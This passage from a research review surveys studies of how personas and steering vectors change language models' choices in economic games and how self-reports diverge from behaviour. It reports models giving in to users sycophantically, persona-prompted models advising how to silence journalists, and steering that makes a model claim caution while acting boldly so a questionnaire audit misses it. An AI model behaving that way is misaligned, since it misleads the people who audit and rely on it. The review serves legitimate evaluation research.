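They also varied details that should not matter, such as capital letters, the partner's pronoun and which option came first. The model played one round of the dictator game and six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma:

| Persona | Average share given, dictator game | Cooperative moves, prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Altruistic | 44% | 67% |
| Cooperative | 38% | 62% |
| Control | 18% | 56% |
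| Selfish | 5% | 41% |
| Competitive | 3% | 34% |

The personas' order is the same in both games and fits their descriptions. Altruistic personas gave freely even though every player was told that the goal was to earn money for themselves. But the difference between altruistic and cooperative personas was not statistically significant in the dictator game, so the model distinguished kind personas from unkind ones more clearly than it did these two kind types.

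### Giving a model only an identity

Most simulated populations use personas that describe who someone is but not how generous they are. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, tested whether such personas affect how much a model gives. Ten models, from Phi-3 3.8B to Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o, each played 10,000 dictator games. Every game used a new random persona, which included an age, sex, education, job, income and Myers-Briggs type. Ma also varied whether the recipient was a friend, a stranger, or a stranger the player would meet afterwards, and some versions let the player take money as well as give it.

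Most models gave either nothing or exactly half. In human studies, about 36% of people give nothing, 17% give half, 5% give everything, and around two in five give some other amount. Giving the models random personas did not reproduce this spread.

Ma then checked whether each factor changed giving in the same direction as in people. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human direction on 10 of 14 factors, GPT-4o on 2 and Phi-3 3.8B on none. The highest possible score was 12, because human studies disagree about income and people have no equivalent of the temperature setting. The two lowest scores, those of Phi-3 3.8B and Qwen2.5 7B, partly reflect poor arithmetic. Their payoffs added up in fewer than 8% of games, which left little usable data. Arithmetic errors don't explain GPT-4o's low score, since 96% of its games were usable.

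In Ma's results, the ten models matched the human benchmark in 11 of 40 cases for the four demographic factors that had one, 21 of 40 for personality types, and 26 of 40 for features of the situation. The models thus responded more reliably to who was receiving the money than to their own assigned personas.

Richer persona descriptions had little effect on the offers of most models tested in *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026). The study used 60 fictional Americans, each with demographic details and a short character sketch. In its version of the dictator game, the recipient could refuse an offer, but the first player then kept the whole pot. The choice of persona explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but less than 6% in each of six other models. For example, when playing an accountant named Kathleen, Mistral Small 3.1 still made its usual near-equal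 offer, 45%, but justified it by her "professional values".

Changing the description of the game had much larger effects. Mistral Small 3.2 recommended giving about 6% of the pot when advising the first player, but gave about 51% when it took that player's role. When Cook and colleagues presented the same payoffs as a currency trade, offers generally fell towards zero.

### Steering towards altruism

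A persona prompt can act as an instruction about how to play, so a stricter test changes the model's activations instead of the prompt. Sun and Zhang (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5-7B in *Persona Vectors in Games*, using the difference-of-averages method described earlier.

Sun and Zhang built the vector from Qwen's answers to 50 moral dilemmas, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about matters such as charity, volunteering and helping colleagues. Qwen answered each dilemma under five instructions that favoured self-sacrifice and five that favoured self-interest, and GPT-4.1 mini rated every answer for altruism from 0 to 100. Sun and Zhang used only pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the other scored less than 50. The researchers took the vector from layer 20 of Qwen's 28 layers and added it while Qwen played six games, none of which had been used to build it.

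In the dictator game, the average gift rose from $15 without steering to $55 at a dose of 3. That is more than an equal split, so the vector seems to encode self-sacrifice more than fairness. Steering also raised the model's offers in the ultimatum game and the compensation it paid in an "apology game", where it had previously cost the other player $100. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model cooperated more often.

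Steering away from altruism had a much smaller effect. Gifts fell slightly as the dose was lowered to −2, but offers in the dictator and ultimatum games rose again at stronger negative doses. The starting gift was only $15, which left little room to become more selfish. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may also lie along a different direction from altruism, in which case subtracting altruism would not produce selfishness. The text became less coherent at large doses, whether positive or negative, which could explain some of the reversal.

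Cook and colleagues had more success in both directions with a vector built from prompts for a "rationally optimizing" agent and a "fair and equitable" one. Although they extracted the vector from the currency version of the game, it also moved offers in the ordinary version towards zero or half. Gemma 3, which offered nothing by default, moved towards equal splits only at extreme steering strengths. How easily a model becomes generous or selfish evidently depends on its default offer and on which contrast the vector captures.

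### Whether the reasons move with the moves

Sun and Zhang asked for a short justification with every decision. In the dictator game, the reasons changed along with the gifts:

| Average uses per answer | Dose −3 | No steering | Dose 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "utility" | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| "kind" | 0 | 0.02 | 1.1 |

However, the two changed at different rates. At a steering dose of −3, the model wrote about utility far more than usual but was hardly more selfish. In the apology game, raising the dose from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the compensation by only half.

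Stronger steering with a second vector, for forgiveness, made the model's answers sound more forgiving but made it send less money in a trust game. In this game, the model decides how much of $100 to send to a partner. The money triples on the way, and the partner chooses how much to return. The partner had kept everything the last time. Strongly steered answers proposed rebuilding confidence with a careful first step of around $30, whereas unsteered ones sympathised with the partner and pointed to the possible gains from investing. GPT-4.1 mini rated the strongly steered answers as more forgiving.

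Someone who scored only the text would have concluded that the forgiveness vector worked. Part of the gap between the text scores and the amounts of money may exist because the same model selected the examples for the vectors and rated the results. The amounts of money are the better measure because they don't depend on that model's opinion of what sounds forgiving.

### Personas from behavioural data in the ultimatum game

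The ultimatum game, unlike the dictator game, measures willingness to reject unfair offers. Models without personas often lack this willingness. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) found that GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins, whereas people's acceptance rate rises gradually as offers get fairer.

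Kitadai and colleagues tried to correct this with measurements of real people. An earlier survey had given 1,000 Americans a series of tasks with money at stake and calculated 21 indicators for each person, including altruism, trust, patience, risk aversion and willingness to punish. Kitadai and colleagues gave each of 1,000 simulated players one person's indicators, age, sex, country and score on a reasoning test. A shorter version used only 6 indicators. The simulated responders judged the same 1,000 offers that human players had made in another experiment.

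To compare the results with human play, the researchers used the Wasserstein distance. It measures how much of one distribution would have to move, and how far, to turn it into the other, so zero means a perfect match. These are the distances in hundredths:

| Model | Choice | No persona | 6 indicators | 21 indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Offers | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
| GPT-4o | Acceptances | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
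| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Offers | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Acceptances | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Offers | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Acceptances | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |

With the better set of indicators for each model, the distance for acceptances fell by 58% to 69%, but the distance for offers fell by only 14% to 33%. Kitadai and colleagues think that offers are harder because a proposer has to predict the other player's reaction, while a responder only has to judge a number. The averages don't show that Gemini's offers stayed rigid when it was given a persona. They moved from almost exactly 40 coins to a sharp cluster at 50, which happened to be closer to the human pattern. With all 21 indicators, Gemini also rejected too many offers, perhaps because it took each trait too literally.

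The indicators and the human games come from different groups of people, so the results can show that the simulated population resembles a human one, but not that any simulated player makes the same choices as the person it is based on. The study also has no condition in which all 1,000 players share one average profile, so it can't rule out that some of the improvement in acceptances came from mentioning punishment and dislike of inequality, whatever the individual values.

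Results from the one-round games suggest that it is fairly easy to make a model give more by using a persona described as generous or a vector that targets generosity, and that models can also learn from a description to refuse unfair offers. Attempts to make a model less generous than its default work less reliably, and giving it an identity without a stated disposition often changes little.

### Cooperation over several rounds

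It helps to know how a model plays a repeated game before giving it a persona. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, current models defect almost every time, according to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026). Over ten rounds, they differ widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates of 69% to 72% for Anthropic's models and 8% to 57% for Google's. A cooperative persona therefore has much more room to increase cooperation in Google's models.

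A model's strong default behaviour can override its personas completely. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 Portuguese personas for *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, including a trusting psychology student, a car salesman who always thinks of his own gain, and a mechanic who distrusts smooth talkers. Four open models played these personas against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. In each of 15 rounds, the players exchanged a few sentences and then chose at the same time whether to split or steal.

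Both players split in about 74% of the 2,400 rounds, and one stole while the other split in fewer than 11%. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 3B split in every round of most sessions. Trusting and dutiful characters were the most cooperative, as expected. "Analytical" characters stole from a splitting partner at least as readily as self-interested ones, but the analytical group contains only two people, an emotionally detached woman and a man who loves risk. Each character played only eight sessions, spread over four models and two temperature settings, so the ranking of the groups is tentative.

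All these games were in European Portuguese, so they cannot show whether language matters. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Five commercial models played 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves, with the line "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" in the prompt. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector's penalty was 0 and the cooperator's was 10. The researchers also multiplied all four penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged.

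The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points. A positive number means that the personas worked as intended:

| Model | No penalty above 1 | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 (not significant) |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

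With small penalties, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. Grok and Qwen did so at every size of penalty. Han, Huynh and colleagues do not identify the cause, but some models may have treated the penalties as points to collect. The game would then still be a prisoner's dilemma, but with the two options swapped, so a selfish player would choose the one that counts as cooperative. The Chinese and Arabic prompts made this mistake more likely, because they listed penalties and then told the player to maximise a reward.

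That flaw also limits what the experiment shows about language. The language that produced the most cooperation differed from model to model, so English prompts, for example, don't generally make models more cooperative. In four of the five models, cooperation was most sensitive to the size of the penalties when the prompts were in English. A persona that works in one language and with one set of penalties needs to be tested again before it is used with a different language or different penalties.

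### Responding to a partner or following a rule

People who cooperate usually stop when the other side takes advantage of them. Testing whether a cooperative persona does the same requires a partner whose behaviour varies. In the split-or-steal games, both sides split most of the time, and a tit-for-tat player makes the same moves as an unconditional splitter as long as its partner keeps splitting.

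Phelps and Russell tested whether personas adjust to their partner's behavior by using four programmed partners. One always cooperated, one always defected, and two played tit for tat, one opening with cooperation and the other with defection. GPT-3.5's cooperative personas adjusted to their partner. In the March 2023 version, their odds of cooperating were 3.8 times as high with the tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation as with the constant defector. But the control group's odds were 3.1 times as high, so most of this responsiveness was present without the persona. Cooperative personas also treated the tit-for-tat partner that opened with defection much like the constant defector, although it would have returned any cooperation in the next round.

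The more extreme personas came closer to following fixed rules. In the latest of the three versions, altruistic personas cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner, including the one who never cooperated. Selfish and competitive personas in that version showed no significant response to their partners. A model can also follow a fixed rule without a persona. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes GPT-4 as defecting permanently after a single bad experience, even if the other player goes back to cooperating.

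Newer models are not clearly better at reciprocity. In the games run by Han, Huynh and colleagues, a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. In most games, Qwen and Grok either cooperated throughout or defected throughout. Some games resembled tit for tat, but about 95% of those did not exactly fit any standard rule. The paired foraging agents described earlier also hardly reacted when a partner moved towards them.

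Steering a model towards kindness can remove what reciprocity it had. *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts* measured this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

In this 2025 experiment, the typical unsteered model retaliated after every defection and never forgave one. Steering it towards agreeableness cut the median retaliation rate from 1.00 to 0.25 and raised the forgiveness rate from 0 to 0.75. A measure of how easily a partner could exploit the model rose from 0 to 0.44. This generosity is a problem in an assistant that negotiates for a user, because the other side can keep taking without losing the model's cooperation.

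## Comparing what the model says about itself with what it does

The easiest way to check a persona is to ask the model about itself. The Big Five Inventory has 44 short items, and the model answers each with one number, so testing a new persona takes minutes. The same items work for a cautious investor and a generous neighbour, and psychologists have decades of human results to compare with the model's answers. Behavioural tasks take more work, because researchers have to adapt a task for each tendency and run it many times.

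However, a high score may only reflect the wording of the persona. One of the Big Five descriptions in Kocielnik and colleagues' October 2026 steering study contains the words "very enthusiastic, talkative", and in the questionnaire the model rates the statement that it is talkative. When they compared the wording of their descriptions with that of the questionnaire items, the closest match for the Big Five profile was about as close as for a control text written from the items themselves.

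A model can also rate itself as very generous without giving anything away, whereas being generous in a dictator game leaves it with less money. A model may even report accurately that it has no preference, and then choose differently once it has a persona.

### The behavioural tasks

Three linked studies by overlapping teams compared self-reports with behaviour, using these tasks between them:

| Task | What the model does | What the score shows |
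|---|---|---|
| Card game | States how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over, knowing how many are bad | More cards mean more risk |
| Balloon game | States how many times to pump a balloon that earns money with each pump but bursts at an unknown point | More pumps mean more risk |
| Conformity | Answers yes or no to a moral dilemma, then answers again after a user gives the opposite opinion | Switching to the user's answer counts as sycophancy |
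| Confidence | Answers a factual question in one word and rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then rates the same answer again | Honesty, as the match between confidence and accuracy and between the two ratings |
| Implicit association | Assigns words such as "peace" and "violence" to one of two social groups | How closely the pairings follow a stereotype |

In the card game, the chance of avoiding all the bad cards on a board with three of them falls from 59% for a player who turns over 5 cards to 11% for one who turns over 16. People can play a version in which they turn over the cards one by one and see each result, but the models had to name a number in advance and got no feedback.

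The last task also differs from the version for people, who sort words as fast as they can and whose slow responses reveal an association. A model just writes down its pairings, so the test is implicit only because the prompt contains no question about prejudice.

### Agreeable and disciplined personas

In September 2025, Han and colleagues first checked whether traits and behaviour were linked in 12 post-trained models, without any special persona, as they are in people. For example, they tested whether more extraverted self-descriptions went with more risk-taking. About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in humans, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Only Qwen3 235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

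They then gave the models an agreeable persona using three styles of prompt, such as "You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate". This experiment produced the coefficients mentioned earlier, 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy (p = 0.67).

 

These numbers are coefficients from a logistic regression that Han and colleagues fitted to predict, from a model's scores, whether the persona was in the prompt. They do not measure how far the scores moved. With a coefficient of $\beta$, a score one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was there by $e^\beta$. For agreeableness that factor is about 52, so the questionnaire makes the persona easy to detect. For sycophancy it is 1.03, so knowing how often a model gave in to the user hardly helps to detect the persona.

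The single figure for sycophancy leaves out variation across the three prompt styles. The coefficient ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 and was significant for at least one style. A coefficient of 0.32 multiplies the odds by about 1.4, which is small compared with 52. The agreeable persona therefore had a weak effect on conformity that depended on the wording.

Conformity may also be a poor test of this persona, because a compassionate character may have firm views on a moral dilemma. In addition, the model could reply only "yes" or "no", so it could not keep its answer and express it agreeably.

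A second persona, "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented", was meant to raise self-regulation, which is associated with less risk-taking in people. The models did describe themselves as more self-regulated (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9) and, even more clearly, as more conscientious (4.2 to 4.8). In the card game, the coefficients ranged from −0.14 to 0.20 and none was significant. But this persona doesn't mention risk, and the game's prompt includes an instruction to maximise points. A disciplined player might work out the best number of cards, which isn't necessarily low.

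### Asking about the behaviour itself

Broad traits predict specific actions poorly even in people, so the questionnaire might explain why models' answers don't match their behavior. In June 2026, Kocielnik and colleagues tested this by replacing general items with questions from the Theory of Planned Behavior, which ask about one specific action. Before the card game, for example, a model rated how strongly it intended to follow a loss-averse or a gain-seeking strategy in that game. The study covered 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and every task in the table except the balloon game.

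For each model and task, the researchers made about 54 runs, varying the temperature, random seed, system prompt and the strategy in the questions. They correlated the model's answers with how closely its behaviour followed that strategy. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation across the card, conformity and confidence tasks was 0.40, close to the 0.47 usually found in people. Including the implicit-association task lowers the model average to 0.25.

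Big Five scores barely predicted the models' choices under the same conditions. The best correlations for those three tasks were 0.06 to 0.07, and only one of 88 combinations of model, task and trait was significant in the expected direction. Noisy answers don't explain this, because once the models had personas, their answers to items about the same trait agreed with one another about as well as people's do.

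The next step was to ask the questions in one conversation and run the task in another, which is closer to how someone would use a questionnaire to vet an assistant. These are the correlations between self-report and behaviour, with a last column that compares each model's behaviour in the two set-ups:

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behaviour in one set-up against the other |
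|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Conformity | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Implicit association | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

The confidence row uses the model's attitude to well-calibrated confidence, and the other rows use its stated intention.

For conformity, the link disappeared because the questions had been changing the models' behaviour. Models almost never gave in to the user after rating a policy of independent judgement, but in a fresh conversation Qwen3 235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 gave in most of the time. Asking a model about a policy evidently works as a mild instruction to follow it. This also weakens the comparison with people, who usually act some time after they fill in the form, without their answers in front of them.

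Self-reports predicted behavior better for honesty. A model's stated attitude to calibrated confidence still predicted how it handled confidence in a separate conversation, perhaps because both mostly involve giving sensible ratings.

On the implicit-association test, a model's word pairings followed stereotypes more closely in runs where it stated a stronger intention to sort without bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this with people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire, and suggest that safety training has changed what models report about bias more than it has changed their associations. They did not test that explanation, but whatever the cause, a persona's stated intention to be fair-minded is poor evidence that it will be.

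The correlation also varied widely between models. Within the same conversation, it was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which tended to do something less the more it said it intended to do it. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B still showed a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

Kocielnik and colleagues then tried to restore the link between self-reports and behaviour by giving each model 30 different characters to play. Self-reports became more consistent between the two set-ups in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But no model that had lacked this link gained it. For conformity, the correlation across separate conversations rose only from −0.07 to 0.09, and for confidence it fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

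The characters were general ones, chosen for their varied backgrounds and personalities, and none was written to change risk-taking or conformity. The experiment shows that what a character says it will do is a poor guide to what it does. It does not show whether a persona written to change a particular tendency can do so.

### Nine ways to build a steering vector

A questionnaire and a card game are different texts, so a persona prompt might affect a model differently in each. To avoid this, Kocielnik and colleagues added the same steering vector at the same strength in both in October 2026. They tested Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Ministral 3 8B on the card and balloon games, the Big Five Inventory, and a questionnaire about how likely the respondent would be to do each of 30 risky things.

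They built the vectors in nine ways, which fall into four families:

| Source of the vector | Example | Clear shift in choices | Clear shift in self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for the task (2 methods) | "Flip as many cards as possible" | 11 of 16 tests | 24 of 32 tests |
| The model's own choices (2 methods) | No text | 16 of 16 tests | Weak and inconsistent |
| Descriptions of a risk-taker (3 methods) and Big Five profiles (2 methods) | Someone who "seeks thrills and adventure" | 0 of 40 tests | 31 of 40 tests |

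The researchers built a vector from a model's own choices by showing it boards with different odds and payoffs and recording how many cards it tended to turn over on each. The vector is the usual difference of averages, here between the boards where the model would turn over many cards and those where it would turn over few.

Adding any vector to a model's activations changes its answers a little, so the researchers compared each vector's effect with that of random vectors. They added each vector once in the risk-taking direction and once in the opposite direction, took the difference between the two results, and did the same with eight random vectors per model. They counted a shift as clear only if it went in the intended direction and was more than 3.5 times the standard deviation of the random vectors' shifts. In the choice tasks, the typical shift was 42 standard deviations for vectors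 from the model's own choices, 6.2 for those from task instructions, 0.7 for those from descriptions of risk-takers, and 0.4 for those from Big Five profiles.

Only task instructions seemed to move both choices and self-report, but an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible is also an instruction to produce a large number. To separate the effect of risk from the effect of large numbers, the researchers built control vectors from pairs of texts that didn't mention risk, such as "Always choose a large number" and its opposite. A control that contrasted turning over many cards with turning over few, used on its own, moved choices in the card game more than the vector from the risk command did (2.9 against 1.9 in log-odds). Another control, which kept the number fixed and changed only the nouns, from 12 cards to 12 boxes, had no clear effect.

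They then removed the part of each steering vector that pointed along the controls. For a vector $v$ and a single control direction $q$ of length 1, the calculation is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot q)\,q$$

If $v$ is (3, 4) and $q$ is (1, 0), the overlap is 3, and removing it leaves (0, 4). The researchers removed 12 control directions together. Vectors from task instructions then kept only 32% of their effect on choices, and the remaining effect was no larger than random vectors can produce, even at eight times the standard dose. Most of what had looked like risk-taking was a preference for big numbers. The same vectors kept about two-thirds of their effect on self-report.

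Vectors built from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect, so large numbers explain less of that effect. But these vectors don't seem to capture a general willingness to take risks. A vector built from one game had only 7% as much effect on the second game as a vector built from the second game itself. Models presumably turn over more cards when a board has better odds, so the card-game vector may make the model treat every board as a good one, which would not carry over to the balloon game.

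Larger doses made the description vectors more effective only in scattered cases. Their average effect on choices stayed within the random range at up to eight times the standard dose. At twice the standard dose, two vectors made Qwen more cautious in the card game, although both pointed towards risk. At three times the standard dose and above, some vectors clearly moved individual models towards risk, almost always in the balloon game.

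Different vectors controlled self-report and choices, so the researchers could combine them. When they added one of each in the same direction, self-report and choices moved together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report vector, the two moved in opposite directions in 69% to 89% of cases, depending on the model. Someone with access to a model's activations could therefore make it describe itself as cautious while it plays more boldly, and an audit that relied on the questionnaire would miss this.

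### Separate scores for identity and behaviour

Scoring a model's self-descriptions and its behavior separately helps avoid confusing the two. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this with 30 tests for models that have taken on a persona. Persona-adoption depth measures whether the model identifies as the character and keeps doing so under pressure, for example when asked to step out of any role and say who it is. Value drift measures whether the persona makes harmful or misaligned answers more likely. Both scores run from 0 to 1. GPT-4.1 judges the replies, even when it is also the model being tested.

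Berczi and colleagues turned GPT-4.1 into Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books, in four ways:

| Method | Persona-adoption depth | Value drift |
|---|---|---|
| 32 biographical examples in the prompt | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Training that ties the persona to a tag, with the tag present | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Ordinary training on the persona | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| A two-sentence system prompt | 0.99 | 0.64 |

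All four versions introduced themselves as Voldemort. When asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, the version built from examples refused and the others gave advice. A second judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, ranked the methods by adoption depth in the same order as the first judge, and its value-drift scores differed from the first judge's by no more than 0.06.

The system prompt's wording affected the model's behaviour more than the identity it claimed. Four versions that told the model to play the part or stay in character gave value-drift scores between 0.56 and 0.66. The sentence "You are Lord Voldemort." alone gave a value drift of only 0.18, although adoption depth was still 0.85. Stating that the persona applies to every answer, as well as naming the character, may therefore help change what a model does.

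Adoption depth also varied by model. With system prompts, it was 0.96 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.35 in Claude Haiku 4.5, which usually answered the identity questions but kept more of its assistant character. GPT-4o adopted a persona called Spiral with a depth of 0.81 but refused all 40 harmful requests.

No combination of model, persona and method had high value drift with low adoption depth. This suggests a limited use for self-reports. If a model does not identify as its character, the character's values have probably not affected its behaviour. The pattern may not hold outside named characters, because the vectors that Kocielnik and colleagues built from models' own choices changed behaviour but had little effect on self-reports.

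Value drift measures only movement towards harm. The benign persona, Marie Curie, scored near zero however fully a model adopted her, and so would a persona that made a model thriftier or more patient. Most of the tests also score written answers to provocative questions rather than choices with something at stake. Identity scores depend on how the question is worded. For one trained persona, the score on an identity question fell from 0.80 to zero when the researchers replaced a leading version of the question with an open one.

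### Why some risk personas do change choices

These results are hard to reconcile with two experiments described earlier, Okada and colleagues' foraging game and Mazyaki and colleagues' lottery list, in which risk personas did change choices. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy, but researchers have tested only some of them.

The best-tested difference is between prompting and steering. Kocielnik and colleagues also put the texts they had used to make their vectors into system prompts. A prompt typically had 11 times as much effect as the vector at its standard dose. Prompts that described a risk-taker or a Big Five profile moved choices in the intended direction in all 12 combinations of text and model, compared with 9 of 12 for the vectors. For the thrill-seeking description, even a vector at eight times the standard dose had 7% of the prompt's effect on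 choices.

Kocielnik and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the gap remains under prompting, because the descriptions moved self-report nearly six times as much as choices. But that ratio doesn't show whether choices moved a little or a lot. Their finding that descriptions almost never clearly moved choices applies to steering, not to persona prompts.

Prompting can't be the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues also used prompts and found little effect. Their personas described agreeableness and discipline, whereas the foraging and lottery personas mentioned risk directly. Wording does matter in the foraging game, where personas that mentioned risk moved the same model further than Big Five personas did. With steering, a vector built from descriptions that mention gambling and speculative shares clearly moved three of the four models towards risk, but only at three or more times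 the standard dose.

Studies have only partly tested whether model size matters. The steering study used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the foraging agents ran on one with 70 billion. In the lottery study, Llama 3.1 70B responded to its persona, while the 8B version hardly did. But that comparison covers only one pair of models, and the smaller one often gave unusable answers. Liu and colleagues showed that training can change small models' choices. Han and colleagues tested models from 1.5 to 405 billion parameters but pooled them when measuring the effect of personas.

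The choice of model may matter more than its size. Llama 3.3 70B, which played the foraging game, was one of only two models in the June 2026 study whose stated intentions predicted their behaviour in a separate conversation. The foraging personas consist largely of stated intentions, so Okada and colleagues may have picked a model unusually likely to act on them. Nobody has run the same personas on a model whose stated intentions don't predict its behaviour.

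No one has tested the role of feedback directly either. Foraging agents received the results of all their earlier rounds, while the card and balloon players received none. Feedback can't be necessary, because choices still changed on the lottery list, which gave none. But the foraging record also included the agents' own past moves, and a model shown its own bold moves may keep playing boldly, much as models that had just rated a policy tended to follow it.

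The scoring could also hide an effect. In the steering study, the score for the card game compares the probability of turning over more than 16 cards with the probability of turning over 16 or fewer. A persona that moved a model from four cards to eight might barely change this score, whereas a similar shift would be obvious on the foraging track.

One experiment could separate most of these explanations by giving the foraging personas to a small and a large model from the same family, as prompts and as vectors, and having both models play the card game with and without a record of earlier rounds. Measuring the average number of cards as well as the log-odds would show whether the original measure missed smaller shifts.

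## Unintended changes that come with a persona

A persona that changes the tendency it targets can also change other choices. Spillover is any such change that the persona's author did not intend. Suppose a researcher makes a simulated shopper fond of risk, and the shopper also starts to pick brighter clothes. This would hardly matter in a study of insurance, but in a study of advertising, part of the apparent effect of risk attitude would be an effect of colour.

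### A risk persona and the colour of a phone case

*Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) measures spillover with two kinds of question. Some test the tendency the persona is meant to change. For example, the user can choose between two sales regions with the same expected volume, one with erratic sales and one with steady sales. Others should have nothing to do with risk, such as a choice between a strong tangerine phone case and a washed pewter one with the same price, fit and grip. The researchers switched the persona from liking variable outcomes to liking stable ones and checked whether the choice of phone case changed too.

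They measured the change as a total variation distance, which adds up the differences in each option's probability and halves the sum:

$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{o}\left|P_1(o) - P_2(o)\right|$$

Here $P_1(o)$ and $P_2(o)$ are the probabilities of option $o$ under the two personas. Suppose the model picks the vivid case 70% of the time under one persona and 40% under the other, so it picks the muted case 30% and 60% of the time. Each probability changes by 0.30, and the distance is half the sum of those changes, or 0.30. A distance of 0 means the persona made no difference, and 1 means it reversed the choice completely. Ren and colleagues counted anything above 0.15 as a shift, so this example would count. They calculated the distance separately for each order of the options before averaging, so that opposite changes could not cancel out.

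The prompt treated the user's taste in colour in one of three ways. It left the preference unstated, stated one, or declared that the user had none. When it said nothing, a shift was not really a mistake, because people who like risk may well like bright colours and the model had to guess. The other two conditions remove the need to guess:

| Colour preference | Sentence in the prompt | Test cases with a shift |
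|---|---|---|
| Stated | "The user strongly prefers muted, understated finishes." | 0% to 3.6% |
| Declared absent | "The user has no consistent leaning in colour saturation." | 37.7% to 76.3% |

The ranges cover five open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters and 477 test cases, some of which pair patience with a taste for audible feedback instead of risk with colour. Ren and colleagues call the difference between the two rows the neutrality gap. The test requires only that, for a user without a colour preference, attitude to risk make no difference to the choice of colour. Such a user could choose tangerine every time instead of half the time.

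The 477 cases reuse just 40 question texts, so the percentages are less precise than they look. But the result held on 160 new questions. Shifts remained in 51% to 81% of them when the prompt declared no preference, and in almost none when it stated one. Cases that shifted both when the preference was unstated and when it was declared absent nearly always shifted in the same direction (1,237 of 1,240), so the declaration apparently leaves the original association in place. Stating a mild preference also prevents shifts less well than stating a strong one. In Gemma 2 27B, up to 13% of cases shifted when the prompt said "somewhat" instead of "strongly".

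Models may link risk with vivid colours because both are intense. To test this, the researchers used red and blue options of equal saturation. OLMo 2 32B and Qwen3 32B then hardly shifted, but Gemma 2 27B and Qwen3.5 9B still shifted on more than four-fifths of the questions. Intensity therefore explains the link in only some of the models.

Larger commercial models have the same associations, at least when the prompt says nothing about taste. Eight such models chose bold wallpapers, unusual ringtones and similar options an average of 43 percentage points more often with a risk-seeking profile than with a cautious one. The increase ranged from 10 points in Kimi K2.6 to 80 in Gemini 3 Flash. In more detailed tests of Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, punctual and detail-oriented personas had little effect on such choices, so simply having a persona does not explain the increase.

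Stating a preference can also cause spillover in the other direction, from the preference to decisions about risk. A stated liking for muted colours made Qwen3 32B less willing to take on the region with variable sales, and the risk persona kept only 82% of its usual effect.

### How a brochure changed an investment result

Spillover can distort the result a study is designed to measure. Ren and colleagues gave the same kind of personas 60 choices between a steadier and a more volatile fund. They stated in the prompt that the user had no colour preference and that the colours of the funds' brochures were random.

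When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, switching from the cautious to the risk-seeking persona raised the share choosing that fund by 95.0 percentage points. When the researchers swapped the brochure colours, the same switch raised it by only 69.5 points. The funds themselves had not changed, so 25.5 points of the estimated effect depended on irrelevant brochure colours.

That figure is an average over five models with very different results. The gap was 53.6 points in OLMo 2 32B, 49.9 in Qwen3 32B and 25.6 in Gemma 2 27B, but close to zero in Qwen2.5 32B and Mistral Small 3.1. The usual remedy is to use both colour arrangements equally often and average the results. In OLMo, this gives an effect of 71 points, compared with 99 when the brochures had no colours. Because the average is also wrong, it is safer to leave the colours out than to balance them.

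Asking the models about the user would not have revealed the problem. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 2 27B correctly reported that the user had no colour preference at least 97% of the time, and the brochure did not change how risky they judged the volatile fund to be.

### Where the unwanted influence enters

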